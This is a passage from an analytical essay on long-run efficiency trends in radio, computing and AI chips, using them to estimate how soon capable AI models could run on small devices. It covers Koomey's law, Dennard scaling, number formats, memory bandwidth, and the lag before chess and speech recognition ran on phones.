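Marconi may not have heard the signal. MacKeand and Cross estimate that it was typically 4,000 times weaker than the noise in his untuned receiver. They allow for the spark's sharp peaks and the ear's ability to pick out a pattern making up a factor of about 1,000, and conclude that he probably heard high-frequency by-products of the spark. Belrose concludes that the signal was inaudible, mainly because it would have been absorbed in daylight at its likely frequency of about 850 kilohertz. There is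 better evidence from February 1902, when Marconi sailed west on the liner *Philadelphia* and recorded Poldhu's messages on paper tape at 1,550 miles and the letter S at up to 2,100 miles. The ship's captain signed the tapes.

Poldhu's antenna was a fan of about fifty wires between two 160-foot masts, while Holm's is a 13-metre wire. WSPR needs clocks at both ends that agree to within about a second, and software with filters only about 1.5 hertz wide. Hundreds of stations around the world listen for WSPR signals, and a signal counts as a success if any one of them receives it.

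Progress between the two dates was uneven. Marconi's engineers first made the service more reliable by using more power. Belrose puts the later transatlantic stations in Ireland and Nova Scotia at 100 to 300 kilowatts, roughly 10 to 30 times what Poldhu had used. The engineers also moved to lower frequencies, reaching 45 kilohertz by late 1907, because experience had convinced them that lower frequencies travelled farther. Governments left amateurs the frequencies above 1,500 kilohertz, which experts considered useless. Largely through the amateurs' work, engineers learned in the 1920s that these short waves could cross oceans, and WSPR now uses them. Part of the gain in the table therefore came from abandoning a mistaken design rule, which nobody could have predicted from the power of the stations built before 1920.

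### Shrinking the receiver

Marconi's 1901 receiver had no amplifier, so the transmitter had to be powerful enough for the arriving signal to work the earpiece. Vacuum valves began replacing the Marconi company's earlier detectors in about 1913. They amplified faint signals using the receiver's own power supply, so receivers used more power but transmitters could be weaker.

A typical mains-powered valve radio of the 1940s was a tabletop set that drew about 30 watts, much of it to keep the valves' filaments hot. Transistors have no filament. The first commercial transistor radio, the Regency TR-1 of 1954, measured about 13 by 8 by 3 centimetres and ran on roughly a tenth of a watt from a battery. That is about 300 times less power, though the TR-1 also played much more quietly. By the early 1970s a single chip could perform most of the functions of an AM receiver on less than a milliwatt,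 not counting the loudspeaker.

Modern receiver chips can use billions of times less power than the valve set. Wentzloff, Alghaihab and colleagues (2021) surveyed 191 receivers published since 2005, some of which run on less than 10 nanowatts. These use so little power partly because they do less. Most receive under a thousand bits per second, and in the survey a tenfold increase in data rate or range takes about ten times the power. Many also work poorly when other transmitters are nearby, and published results cover this for only 43 of 179 low-power designs.

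A wake-up receiver listens for a short call and then switches on the main radio. A Wi-Fi wake-up receiver needs less than 100 microwatts, under a hundredth of what a full Wi-Fi radio uses. The saving matters because small wireless devices spend much of their communication energy staying synchronised with the network rather than sending data. But a wake-up receiver can't replace the main radio, so plotting its power on the same curve as an ordinary radio's would exaggerate progress.

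### Direct evidence on energy

Hardly anyone has tracked the energy use of wireless devices over time. Koomey, Matthews and Williams (2013), in *Smart Everything*, found no definitive study and offered two data points they called anecdotal.

One estimate of radio efficiency is for mesh networks, in which small sensors pass messages to one another. The founder of a company that pioneered them told Koomey that the power a sensor needs while transmitting had fallen about tenfold in a decade, so efficiency doubled every three years, or grew 26% a year. Another estimate is for phones. Between the first battery-powered cell phone and a simple model sold in 2011, talk time took almost eight years to double on average, which is growth of about 9% a year. Koomey and colleagues expected phones to improve more slowly because they are more complex and harder to optimise. Both rates are well below the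 rate they report for computers over the same decades.

Talk time also rises when batteries improve, so on its own it overstates the radio's gains in efficiency. Lithium-ion cells stored about 2.5 times as much energy per kilogram in 2010 as in 1991, a gain of 5% a year. The transmission figure is limited too, because it measures power rather than energy per bit.

For mobile networks, Björnson and Larsson cite a study of 4G, the generation before 5G. A large 4G site drew 1.35 kilowatts while delivering 28 million bits per second, or about 20,000 bits per joule. Research papers on 5G gave values around 10 million bits per joule, 500 times better. Spread over the roughly ten years between generations, that gain would be 86% a year, but it compares existing 4G base stations with estimates for 5G networks that nobody had yet built. The international requirements for 5G list energy efficiency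 but set no measurable target for it.

### The cellular idea and a change of rate

Records of wireless speed go back much further than records of wireless energy use. Amaya and Magee collected the peak performance of wireless systems from the telegraph of 1895 to the standards of 2007, measured by throughput (bits carried per second), spectral efficiency, and coverage density (bits per second available per square metre of ground). They fitted an exponential curve, y = b × e^(cx), to each measure, where x is time in years.

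| Measure | Period | Exponent c | Growth per year | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 1895–1979 | 0.052 | 5.3% | 13 years | 0.98 |
| Throughput | 1979–2009 | 0.512 | 67% | 1.4 years | 0.91 |
| Spectral efficiency | 1901–2009 | 0.154 | 17% | 4.5 years | 0.96 |
| Coverage density | 1901–2009 | 0.332 | 39% | 2.1 years | 0.90 |

Amaya and Magee quote the exponents as yearly growth rates of about 15% for spectral efficiency, 33% for coverage density, and 5% before 1979 and 51% after for throughput. The table gives higher figures for the same curves because it compounds growth once a year, as elsewhere in these sections. A single curve through all the throughput data has an R² (the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for) of only 0.65, and its exponent of 0.176 doesn't match the growth in either period.

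The break in throughput has been attributed to the cellular design. Before it, one powerful transmitter served a whole city, and each conversation occupied a channel across the entire area. A cellular network divides the city into small cells, each with its own low-power base station, and reuses the same channels in cells that are far enough apart not to interfere. Engineers could later add capacity by making the cells smaller, which the older design did not allow.

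The early data are thin, however, because Amaya and Magee fitted only the leading system at each date, which leaves four points for the 84 years before the break. Two are car telephones, from 1946 and 1962, which they rated by how fast people talk, at 13 bits per spoken word. This gives 70 bits per second for the 1962 system. They rated the American cellular network of 1983 by its data rate of 9,600 bits per second, although it too mainly carried phone calls. Some of the 137-fold jump between the two therefore comes from the change in rating method. Growth in the following decades doesn't have this problem, because engineers were building data networks by then, so the acceleration is probably real but its exact size is doubtful.

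The starting value for spectral efficiency also looks unreliable. Amaya and Magee divide Poldhu's one bit per second by a bandwidth of 850 kilohertz, citing Belrose, but Belrose gives 850 kilohertz as the station's transmitting frequency. If the signal occupied a tenth of that bandwidth, the exponent would fall from 0.154 to about 0.13.

None of the three measures includes energy use. An operator can raise throughput by using more power, and by Shannon's formula a higher spectral efficiency raises the minimum energy per bit. Amaya and Magee extended their trend to 30 bits per second per hertz around 2015. With a single antenna at each end, that would take about 50 million times the lowest energy per bit the formula allows at any spectral efficiency, so only systems with many antennas sending parallel streams could reach it at reasonable power. Coverage density is the measure most closely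 tied to energy, because signals travel a shorter distance in smaller cells. In open space, halving the distance cuts the transmitted energy to a quarter, but every extra cell needs another base station that draws power all day.

A forecaster in 1979 who extended the old throughput curve by thirty years would have predicted a 4.7-fold improvement. The curve fitted to later data rises 4.7-million-fold over the same period. As with the filament bulb, a long record of slow growth was a poor guide to later progress, here because the limit came from how engineers arranged the system. The same could happen to AI if a new way of building models changed how much memory or energy a given capability needs. But neither case shows how often such changes occur.

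Cellular networks also let phones shrink because mains-powered equipment, such as the 1.35-kilowatt site in the 4G study, does much of the work. A phone can likewise stay small by sending questions to an AI model in a data centre. The history of radio is therefore better evidence that people will use AI through small devices than that the models will soon run on them.

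## Computing

AI models run on computers, so the efficiency record of computers is a direct input to an AI forecast as well as a comparison. Computers also improved much faster than the other technologies. Their efficiency rose by about 56% a year for more than sixty years, while that of British lighting rose by 5.6% a year in its best half-century.

### Koomey's law

*Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) plotted computations per kilowatt-hour for machines from ENIAC, the vacuum-tube computer unveiled in 1946, to the PCs and servers of 2009. Efficiency doubled every 1.57 years, or grew about 56% a year, a trend now called Koomey's law.

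Each machine's energy efficiency is the number of computations it could do in an hour at full load divided by the electricity it used in that hour. Most of the speeds came from the economist William Nordhaus, who had estimated the performance of more than 200 computers using a mix of benchmarks meant to reflect the growing complexity of computing tasks.

Power figures were harder to find. *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2009), an earlier version of the study, uses only measured power, because guessing it would have added more error than anything else in the calculation. Koomey and his colleagues took measurements from surveys of the 1950s and 1960s and from a 1978 paper on the Cray-1 supercomputer, and Koomey metered a collector's Altair 8800, Apple II and Osborne 1. When a machine with known power was missing from Nordhaus's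 list, they scaled its speed from other benchmarks. A different choice of benchmark would have changed those speeds by −8% to +20%, which hardly matters on a curve that rises about a trillionfold.

| Machines | Period | Doubling time | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum-tube computers | 1946–1958 | 1.35 years | 67% |
| Personal computers | 1975–2009 | 1.52 years | 58% |
| All machines | 1946–2009 | 1.57 years | 56% |

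Energy efficiency improved even faster when transistors replaced tubes. Between 1959 and 1961, the most efficient computers were about a hundred times as efficient as the least efficient. Progress then slowed while engineers built computers from separate transistors, before the microprocessor put them all on one chip.

Koomey and colleagues also give a 40,000-fold gain between 1985 and 2009. That is 15.3 doublings in 24 years, or one every 1.57 years, exactly the headline rate. But they read the gain off their fitted line, so the match confirms the arithmetic, not how well the line fits those 24 years.

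The published doubling time of 1.57 years fits the data from 2000 to 2009 badly. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey re-analysed the 2011 data and found that efficiency doubled every 2.6 years after 2000, or grew 31% a year. If efficiency doubled every 1.57 years until 2000 and every 2.6 years after that, it rose about 8,000-fold from 1985 to 2009, a fifth of the published figure. Data from the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 lie almost exactly on the slower trend.

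### Why smaller transistors saved energy, and why the saving shrank

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. To turn it on, a circuit moves charge onto a part called the gate, which takes roughly

energy per switch = C × V²

where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the gate holds per volt. A smaller gate holds less charge.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that shrinking a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor k cuts the energy of each switch by a factor of k³, because capacitance falls by k and the square of the voltage by k². The transistor also switches k times faster, so its power falls by k². Since k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the power per square millimetre stays the same. A chip of the same size can therefore do k³ times as much switching without running hotter. Engineers call this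 Dennard scaling.

Under Dennard scaling, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by a factor of k cuts the energy it uses per switch by a factor of k³. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, k is √2 over that period and k³ is 2.83, so energy efficiency doubles every 1.33 years. In practice, the energy efficiency of personal computers doubled every 1.52 years. Real chips followed Dennard scaling only roughly, and computers also lose energy in power supplies, disks and other parts that improved more slowly.

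Voltage could not keep falling because a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, and a chip with a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold to stay fast. At room temperature, each 60-millivolt cut in the threshold can raise the leakage as much as tenfold. That figure depends on temperature, not the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor does not help. Koomey dates the end of Dennard scaling to about 2000, and supply voltages have since stayed near one volt.

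At a fixed voltage, shrinking transistors by a factor of k cuts the energy per switch only by a factor of k. If transistor counts still doubled every two years, efficiency would then double every four years. Chips would also run hotter with each generation, because the number of transistors per square millimetre would rise faster than the energy per switch fell. The measured doubling time of 2.6 years lies between this and the old rate, so designers must have found other savings.

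One approach was to use more cores, which are separate processors on the same chip. Two cores at half speed do the same work as one at full speed, and a slower core can run at a slightly lower voltage. If the voltage drops by 20%, each operation takes 36% less energy. This works only for programs that can split their work, and the voltage has a lower limit.

Another way to improve energy efficiency was to build circuits for one kind of job. A general-purpose processor spends much of its energy fetching and scheduling instructions. A circuit that only multiplies grids of numbers, which is most of what an AI model does, can carry out thousands of multiplications per instruction.

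Designers also use fewer bits per number. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so halving the bits cuts the energy to about a quarter. AI models tolerate the lower precision unusually well.

Chipmakers also raised power, which increases speed without improving efficiency. *16 Years of SPEC Power* (2024), an analysis of a standard server benchmark, found that mean power per processor socket at full load rose from 119 watts in tests up to 2010 to 303 watts in tests since 2022. Air cooling becomes impractical at around 400 watts.

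Supercomputers followed a similar path. *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto et al., 2024) found that the best efficiency among leading machines doubled every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023, while performance doubled every 1.85 years. If both trends describe the same machines, their power use roughly tripled over that period. The paper compares 2.29 years with Koomey's original 1.57 and concludes that progress has slowed. The pace is slightly faster than Koomey's figure for the years after 2000, probably because supercomputers adopted specialised chips.

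The slowdown reduces the efficiency gain over a decade from 100-fold, when efficiency doubles every year and a half, to 14-fold, when it doubles every 2.6 years.

### Peak output and typical use

All these rates describe computers running at peak output, but most computers are idle nearly all the time. In *Energy Efficiency of Computing* (Electronic Design, 2016), Koomey and AMD engineer Sam Naffziger estimated that computers run at peak output only 1% to 2% of the time. They proposed a separate measure, typical-use efficiency, which divides an index of a machine's top speed by an index of its average electricity use over a year.

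Suppose a laptop is on for ten hours a day, drawing 30 watts at full load for six minutes and 5 watts the rest of the time. It uses 52.5 watt-hours a day, only 3 of them at full load. If a new design cuts idle power to 0.5 watts, the total falls to about 8 watt-hours. Typical-use efficiency rises more than sixfold, although each calculation uses as much energy as before.

By this measure, the efficiency of AMD's notebook chips doubled about every 1.7 years between 2008 and 2016. For servers, Koomey and Naffziger found a doubling time of 2.9 years at peak output and 1.7 years in typical use, which they assumed to be 10% load. They expected the typical-use rate to slow once idle power approached zero, because energy used during peak periods would then make up most of the total again.

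The faster rate is a poor guide for AI. While a model generates an answer, the chip is busy the whole time, so lower idle power saves almost nothing. If the example laptop ran a model at full load for two of the ten hours, the same cut in idle power would reduce the day's total only from 100 watt-hours to 64. The index also counts a machine with twice the top speed as doing twice the work, which is doubtful for someone who mostly writes email. Companies such as Google and Microsoft keep their servers much busier than ordinary firms do, so their efficiency in use has followed the peak trend.

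### AI chips

The energy efficiency of graphics processors and other accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, has improved at rates close to the post-2000 figure for ordinary computers. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers chips that researchers commonly used for AI from 2010 to 2023. Their efficiency in 32-bit arithmetic rose 26% a year, doubling every 3.0 years. Epoch AI later found a rate of 40% a year, but only for leading chips, and the figures it quotes for the best of them are for 16-bit arithmetic.

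*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measures energy efficiency using the power of the whole site, including cooling and other equipment around the chips. It fits a trend to 57 machines, each among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when it opened between 2019 and early 2025. Efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic rose 1.34-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43), doubling every 2.4 years.

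Nearly all of the gain came from new chips. Better cooling and power conversion added less than 5% a year, and they have little room left to improve because the best sites already waste very little energy. The calculation can't capture every other improvement, though, because where an owner had not disclosed a site's power, Pilz and colleagues estimated it from the number and type of chips, with a fixed allowance for the rest of the computing equipment.

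The best-known machines improved more slowly than the trend. In March 2025 the leader was Colossus, which the company xAI built with 200,000 Nvidia chips and which needed an estimated 300 megawatts. It was a little over 50 times as fast as Summit, the US government machine that led in January 2019, but needed 23 times as much power as Summit's 13 megawatts. Efficiency therefore rose about 2.2-fold in six years, or 14% a year. Two machines are weak evidence against a trend fitted to 57, and Colossus used a chip design from 2022.

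Colossus delivers 0.67 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt. Its main chip, the H100, delivers 1.4 trillion per watt on its own, so more than half the site's power goes to other things. Epoch AI similarly estimates that graphics processors use about 40% of an AI data centre's power.

### How much of the gain comes from number formats

Rubin, the accelerator that Nvidia began selling in 2026, improves on the H100 by an amount that depends on the number format. Nvidia gives figures for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips. The table compares them with those for Colossus, whose 8-bit speed is derived from the H100's. The rates cover 2022 to 2026, the years of the two chip designs.

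| Number format | Colossus, trillion operations per second per watt | Rubin site | Gain | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit on both | 0.67 | 1.6 | 2.4-fold | 24% |
| 8-bit on both | 1.3 | 7.0 | 5.3-fold | 52% |
| 8-bit, then 4-bit | 1.3 | 14 | 10.6-fold | 80% |

With the format fixed at 16 bits, efficiency improved by 24% a year, below the long-run trend. Comparing each chip at its fastest gives 80% a year. Of the 10.6-fold gain in the last row, a factor of 2.4 comes from improvement at 16 bits, and the remaining factor of 4.4 comes from shorter numbers and circuits built specially for them. The exact factors are uncertain because they combine peak speeds from a manufacturer's specification with an estimate of xAI's power use. Nvidia also advertises a higher figure for Rubin, 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second instead of 35, but it assumes the chip can skip many multiplications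 by zero.

Users who need high-precision arithmetic gained little. Across Nvidia's last three chip generations, the speed of ordinary 64-bit arithmetic went from 34 to 40 to 33 trillion operations a second per chip, according to Nvidia's comparison, while 32-bit speed slightly less than doubled.

Google's chips raise the same problem. Its Ironwood accelerator does about 2.8 times as much work per watt as the H100, according to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*, but has no 4-bit arithmetic. Google promises that the successors it announced in 2026 will double Ironwood's performance per watt, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. One of them, the TPU 8t, adds 4-bit arithmetic, which doubles its throughput, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If Google compared each chip in its own fastest format, 4-bit arithmetic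 could account for the TPU 8t's whole improvement.

The gains from using fewer bits are real, since a 4-bit model that answers well is as useful as a 16-bit one, but they can't continue for long because only two more halvings are possible between 4 bits and 1. Compared with 32-bit numbers, chips in Epoch AI's 2023 data ran on average about 8 times faster with 16-bit numbers and about 18 times faster with 4-bit integers. At the usual pace of 32-bit progress, an 18-fold gain would have taken nearly ten years. A forecaster who extends an 80% trend is assuming that another source of gains will replace lower precision.

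### Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic

A chip's memory often limits inference more than its arithmetic speed does, and memory has improved more slowly. In Epoch AI's data, 32-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, memory capacity every 4 years, and bandwidth, the rate at which the chip reads its memory, every 4.1 years. At those rates, a tenfold gain takes about 8 years for arithmetic speed, 13 for capacity and 14 for bandwidth.

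Shorter number formats reduce memory demands less than they speed up arithmetic. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the space a parameter takes, and the traffic needed to read it, to a quarter, while on Rubin it makes arithmetic almost nine times faster. Each move to a shorter format therefore lets a chip run larger models, but leaves its arithmetic circuits idle for longer while data arrives.

The newest chips have narrowed part of this gap. The next table gives per-chip figures for two versions of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the GB200 and GB300, and for Rubin. The Blackwell figures are the rack specifications in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* divided by the 72 chips in a rack.

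| Chip | 4-bit operations per second | Memory | Bandwidth | Bytes read per 1,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (GB200) | 10 quadrillion | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 0.80 |
| Blackwell (GB300) | 15 quadrillion | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 0.53 |
| Rubin | 35 quadrillion | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 0.55 |

From the GB200 to the GB300, Nvidia raised arithmetic speed and memory capacity by about half but did not change bandwidth. With Rubin, it raised bandwidth 2.4-fold, about as much as arithmetic speed, but did not change capacity. Google's TPU 8t has 12.5% more memory than Ironwood but 11.5% less bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* attributes this to cost, because Google chose an older, slower type of memory that is easier to manufacture. Memory has therefore improved slowly partly because of what buyers will pay for.

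Recent progress can look faster on measures that include memory than on measures of arithmetic alone. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that counts memory and the links between chips, while capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt from Rubin as from the GB200 when both run the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking. This kind of measure is more useful because tokens from a fixed model are closer to a fixed service than arithmetic operations are. But "up to" refers to the conditions that favour Rubin most, and neither arithmetic nor bandwidth per chip rose more than 3.5-fold. The rest of the gain must come from software, faster links between chips, and the choice of a test on which the older racks did badly.

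## How long earlier computers and programs took to fit on small devices

Efficiency rates only predict when a small device should catch up with a large one, but for some famous machines and programs the actual date is on record. Phones took 23 to 33 years to match the arithmetic speed of the fastest computers, 12 years to match the best chess computer, and about two years to match a given level of speech recognition on servers.

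### ENIAC, the Cray-1 and ASCI Red

ENIAC weighed 30 tons, filled 1,800 square feet and drew 174 kilowatts, according to Van der Spiegel's *ENIAC* (2003). It took 0.2 milliseconds to add two ten-digit numbers. For its 50th anniversary, Van der Spiegel's students rebuilt it on a chip of 7.44 by 5.29 millimetres, about one four-millionth of the original's floor area. The students kept the old units and decimal arithmetic but replaced the hand-plugged cables with electronic switches set from a PC, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *ENIAC-on-a-Chip*. They made a test chip in 1995, and the Computer History Museum's *ENIAC on-a-Chip* dates the full design to 1996–1997.

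That is a lag of 50 years, but the chip was timed to mark an anniversary, and one with as many transistors could have been made earlier. It has 174,569 transistors, and Intel was already selling a processor with 275,000 in 1985. Measured by speed of addition, the lag is 28 years, because Intel's 8080 of 1974 could add two ten-digit numbers in less than 0.2 milliseconds.

The Cray-1 supercomputer of the late 1970s cost $7 million and had a 115-kilowatt power supply, according to Longbottom's *Cray 1 Supercomputer Performance Comparisons With Home Computers Phones and Tablets*. Published figures for its speed differ, even on the usual test, Linpack, which times a computer solving simultaneous linear equations and counts floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point) per second. MathWorks' *The LINPACK Benchmark* gives 14 million for a Cray-1 in 1977, and Longbottom gives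 27 million. Slashdot's *Mobile Phones vs. Supercomputers of the Past* reports that a modified Motorola Droid phone reached 52 million in 2010, more than 15 times the Cray-1's speed, which implies only about 3.4 million for the Cray-1. The Cray-1's theoretical peak was 160 million.

The Droid beat all three measured speeds, so the lag on Linpack is 33 years. The lag is about 36 years when measured against the theoretical peak, because Longbottom's fastest Android device of 2013 reached 826 million floating-point operations per second.

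The measured speed also depends on the version of the test. insideHPC's *Dongarra Runs LINPACK on the iPad2* (2011) reports that Jack Dongarra, who has kept the Linpack records since the 1970s, estimated that Apple's iPad 2 tablet could reach 1.5 to 1.65 billion operations a second. That would rival the Cray-2, the world's fastest computer 26 years earlier, in 1985. But Longbottom got about 100 million operations a second from a 2012 device with a similar processor design, using the original small version of the problem.

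Longbottom's figures also allow a rough comparison of energy efficiency. The first Raspberry Pi, a small computer released in 2012 with a 5-watt power supply, ran a set of scientific calculations 4.6 times as fast as the Cray-1 while using 1/23,000 of the power. Efficiency therefore rose about 106,000-fold in 34 years, or 41% a year. Koomey's law gives 56% a year, but it is based on better machines than a $70 computer.

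ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, became the first computer to reach a teraflop, or a trillion floating-point operations a second, in December 1996, according to the laboratory's *Sandia's ASCI Red, world's first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned*. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* gives its Linpack speed in the June 1997 ranking as 1.068 teraflops. Tech Monitor puts its peak power at 850 kilowatts, while Nvidia's announcement of the Tegra X1 chip, in Android Police's *Nvidia announces the new Tegra X1 mobile chipset* (2015), gives 500 kilowatts plus another 500 for cooling.

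Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, but consumer chips first reached a teraflop with shorter ones. AMD (2008) launched the first teraflop graphics card, which cost about $200 and reached that speed in 32-bit arithmetic. The first card to reach a teraflop in 64-bit arithmetic came four years later, by AMD's account in Engadget's *AMD launches Radeon HD 7970 GHz Edition, demands rematch with NVIDIA* (2012). Nvidia's Tegra X1, a chip for mobile devices, passed a teraflop in January 2015, but only with 16-bit numbers. At 32 bits it reached about half that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Announces Maxwell-Powered Tegra X1 SoC At CES*. Estimates of phone graphics chips' peak speed suggest that phones reached a 32-bit teraflop around 2020. In 64-bit arithmetic, which phone graphics chips mostly lack, a phone may still be slower than ASCI Red. All these consumer figures are theoretical peaks, while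 ASCI Red's is a measured speed, so the true lags are somewhat longer.

Small devices can also match an older supercomputer's arithmetic speed more easily than its memory. ASCI Red had 1,212 GB of memory, about a hundred times as much as a phone has in 2026. It could have held GPT-4's parameters, which take 900 GB at 4 bits each.

### Chess

On 11 May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov (Hsu 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*). It had 480 special-purpose chess chips and examined 200 million positions a second. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz, running on a PC, beat Kasparov's successor as champion, Vladimir Kramnik. A home PC of about that time examined 4.45 million positions a second (Coding Horror, *Chess*), about a forty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate.

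Phones followed in August 2009, when Pocket Fritz 4 scored 9.5 out of 10 at a tournament in Buenos Aires. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) puts its performance at 2938 Elo. Kasparov's highest rating was 2851. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points. The program ran on an HTC phone with a 528-megahertz processor, according to HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009*. Its speed is usually given as under 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's.

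The tournament field was much weaker than Kasparov, so the score alone does not prove that the phone was as good as Deep Blue. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* compares the quality of their moves, as judged by a strong later program. Deep Blue's moves in the 1997 match rate 2850 ± 190, and Pocket Fritz's rate 2905 ± 165. The phone was probably about as strong, though the margins are wide and accurate moves are easier to find against weaker opponents.

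*Measuring hardware overhang* (Michael Hippke, 2020) estimates that an ordinary desktop computer could have beaten Kasparov in 1994, three years before Deep Blue did, if anyone had known how to write the program. Hippke limited how many positions the modern program Stockfish 8 could examine and had it play thousands of games to see how its rating fell. It dropped to Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions a second, about the speed of a 100-megahertz Intel 486 PC from 1994. The test kept memory at modern levels, which makes the old PC look stronger than it was. Programmers also tune modern chess programs through huge numbers of test games, and nobody in 1994 had the computers to play them.

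### Better chips or better search

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and the number of positions multiplies with each level it searches. Much of the improvement in software came from skipping more of these positions. A program that has found a good move can stop examining an alternative as soon as it finds one reply that makes the alternative worse. Later programs also search unpromising moves less deeply. Regan estimates that the number of positions grows about sixfold per level with the basic method and less than twofold with the later ones.

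Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, with hardware responsible for roughly half. Grace calls the estimates of hardware's share very noisy. For example, the testers for one rating list switched to faster computers around the time a much stronger program appeared, so both contributed to the jump in ratings.

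Later experiments separated software gains from hardware gains by running old and new programs under controlled conditions. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing to play as well as the newer one. Over the same period, a good PC processor became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish. Software therefore improved by 54% a year and hardware by 30%, and together they doubled effective speed every year. The tests used games of 30 seconds or less, and the ratio could differ at tournament pace.

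*Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) tested the same question by playing a 2014 chess program on a phone against a 2006 program on a desktop computer that ran chess software about 50 times faster. The phone won 5–1. Six games is a small sample, but if the phone was at least as strong, eight years of software improvements were equivalent to at least a 50-fold increase in hardware speed, or 63% a year.

The split also depends on the machine chosen for the comparison. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* points out that programmers tune each program to the computers of its day. An old program wastes much of a new computer's extra power, so comparing old and new programs on a new computer can make software progress look larger than comparing them on an old one. The test on old hardware is closer to the small-device question of how little computing the newer program needs.

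*The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes more of the improvement to computing power, with a share of 49% to 94% across chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Software and computers both improved steadily over the same decades, so a statistical split between them is hard to trust. Designers in these fields also bought bigger machines, so their computing power grew faster than chips improved. Phones can't gain computing power by getting bigger.

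### Speech recognition

Google added voice search to its iPhone app in 2008. The phone recorded the question and sent it to Google's servers, which turned it into text. By Google's figures, the servers got 23% of words wrong in 2013 and 8% in 2015.

In 2016 Google engineers described a speech recogniser that ran entirely on a Nexus 5, a phone from 2013, and got 13.5% of words wrong in open-ended dictation. That was roughly five or six more errors per hundred words than server-based recognition made. If the servers improved steadily, they reached 13.5% in about 2014, so the phone was about two years behind. This estimate is rough because the error rates come from different recordings.

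In 2019 Google gave its Pixel phones a speech recogniser that it described as being as accurate as its conventional server models, though only for American English. The recogniser used one neural network in place of several separate components, and quantization helped shrink it from 450 MB to 80 MB.

### Why the lags differ

| Capability | Large machine | Small device | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC's speed of addition | 1946 | single chip, 1974 | 28 years |
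| ENIAC's full design | 1946 | single chip, about 1996 | 50 years |
| Cray-1's measured Linpack speed | 1977 | phone, 2010 | 33 years |
| Cray-2's Linpack speed | 1985 | tablet, 2011 | 26 years |
| One teraflop, 32-bit on the small device | 1996 | graphics card, 2008 | 12 years |
| One teraflop, 64-bit | 1996 | graphics card, 2012 | 16 years |
| One teraflop, 32-bit on the small device | 1996 | phone, about 2020 | 23 years |
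| Chess at world-champion level | 1997 | PC, 2006 | 10 years |
| Chess at world-champion level | 1997 | phone, 2009 | 12 years |
| Speech recognition with 13.5% errors | about 2014 | phone, 2016 | 2 years |

In the hardware rows, the task is a fixed amount of arithmetic, so only better chips or a switch to numbers with fewer bits can shorten the lag. In chess and speech, the task is to produce a result, and better methods do that with less arithmetic, so improvements in both methods and chips shorten the lag.

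Deep Blue searched about 10,000 times as many positions per second as the 2009 phone. At Hippke's rate of 30% a year for hardware alone, closing that gap would take 35 years. At the combined rate for hardware and software, a doubling every year, it would take 13, close to the actual 12. The match is partly luck, because the rates come from desktop computers in a later period.

Speech recognition was also easier to move to phones because Google's servers handled many users at once, while a phone serves only one. A service can run in a data centre for its owner's convenience, even when each request needs little computing. In that case, the lag reflects how long the owner took to shrink the program, and phones may have been powerful enough years earlier.

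### Missing cases

The table includes only cases where a small device caught up and someone thought to record it. Grace's data on Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, suggest how much such selection can distort a rate. In competitions, where organisers set the problems before anyone knew the results, programs improved by 5% to 15% a year. One researcher's collection, chosen to illustrate fast progress, includes a problem whose solution time fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001, or 5.6-fold a year. Programs failed to solve another problem in the same collection within 3,000 seconds in every year tested.

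The tasks are also narrow. Chess has short rules, and a program can make up for missing knowledge by searching further ahead. Complete tables of perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces took up 140 terabytes when Regan wrote, far more than a phone can store, but Hippke estimates that such tables add only about 50 Elo points. A language model asked for an obscure fact it hasn't stored has no comparable way to work it out.

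In Hippke's tests, neural networks, which are closer to today's AI, also scaled down to slow hardware less well. At the speed of a 1990s PC, the neural chess program Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish to play equally well, and a large network might not have fit in the PC's memory.

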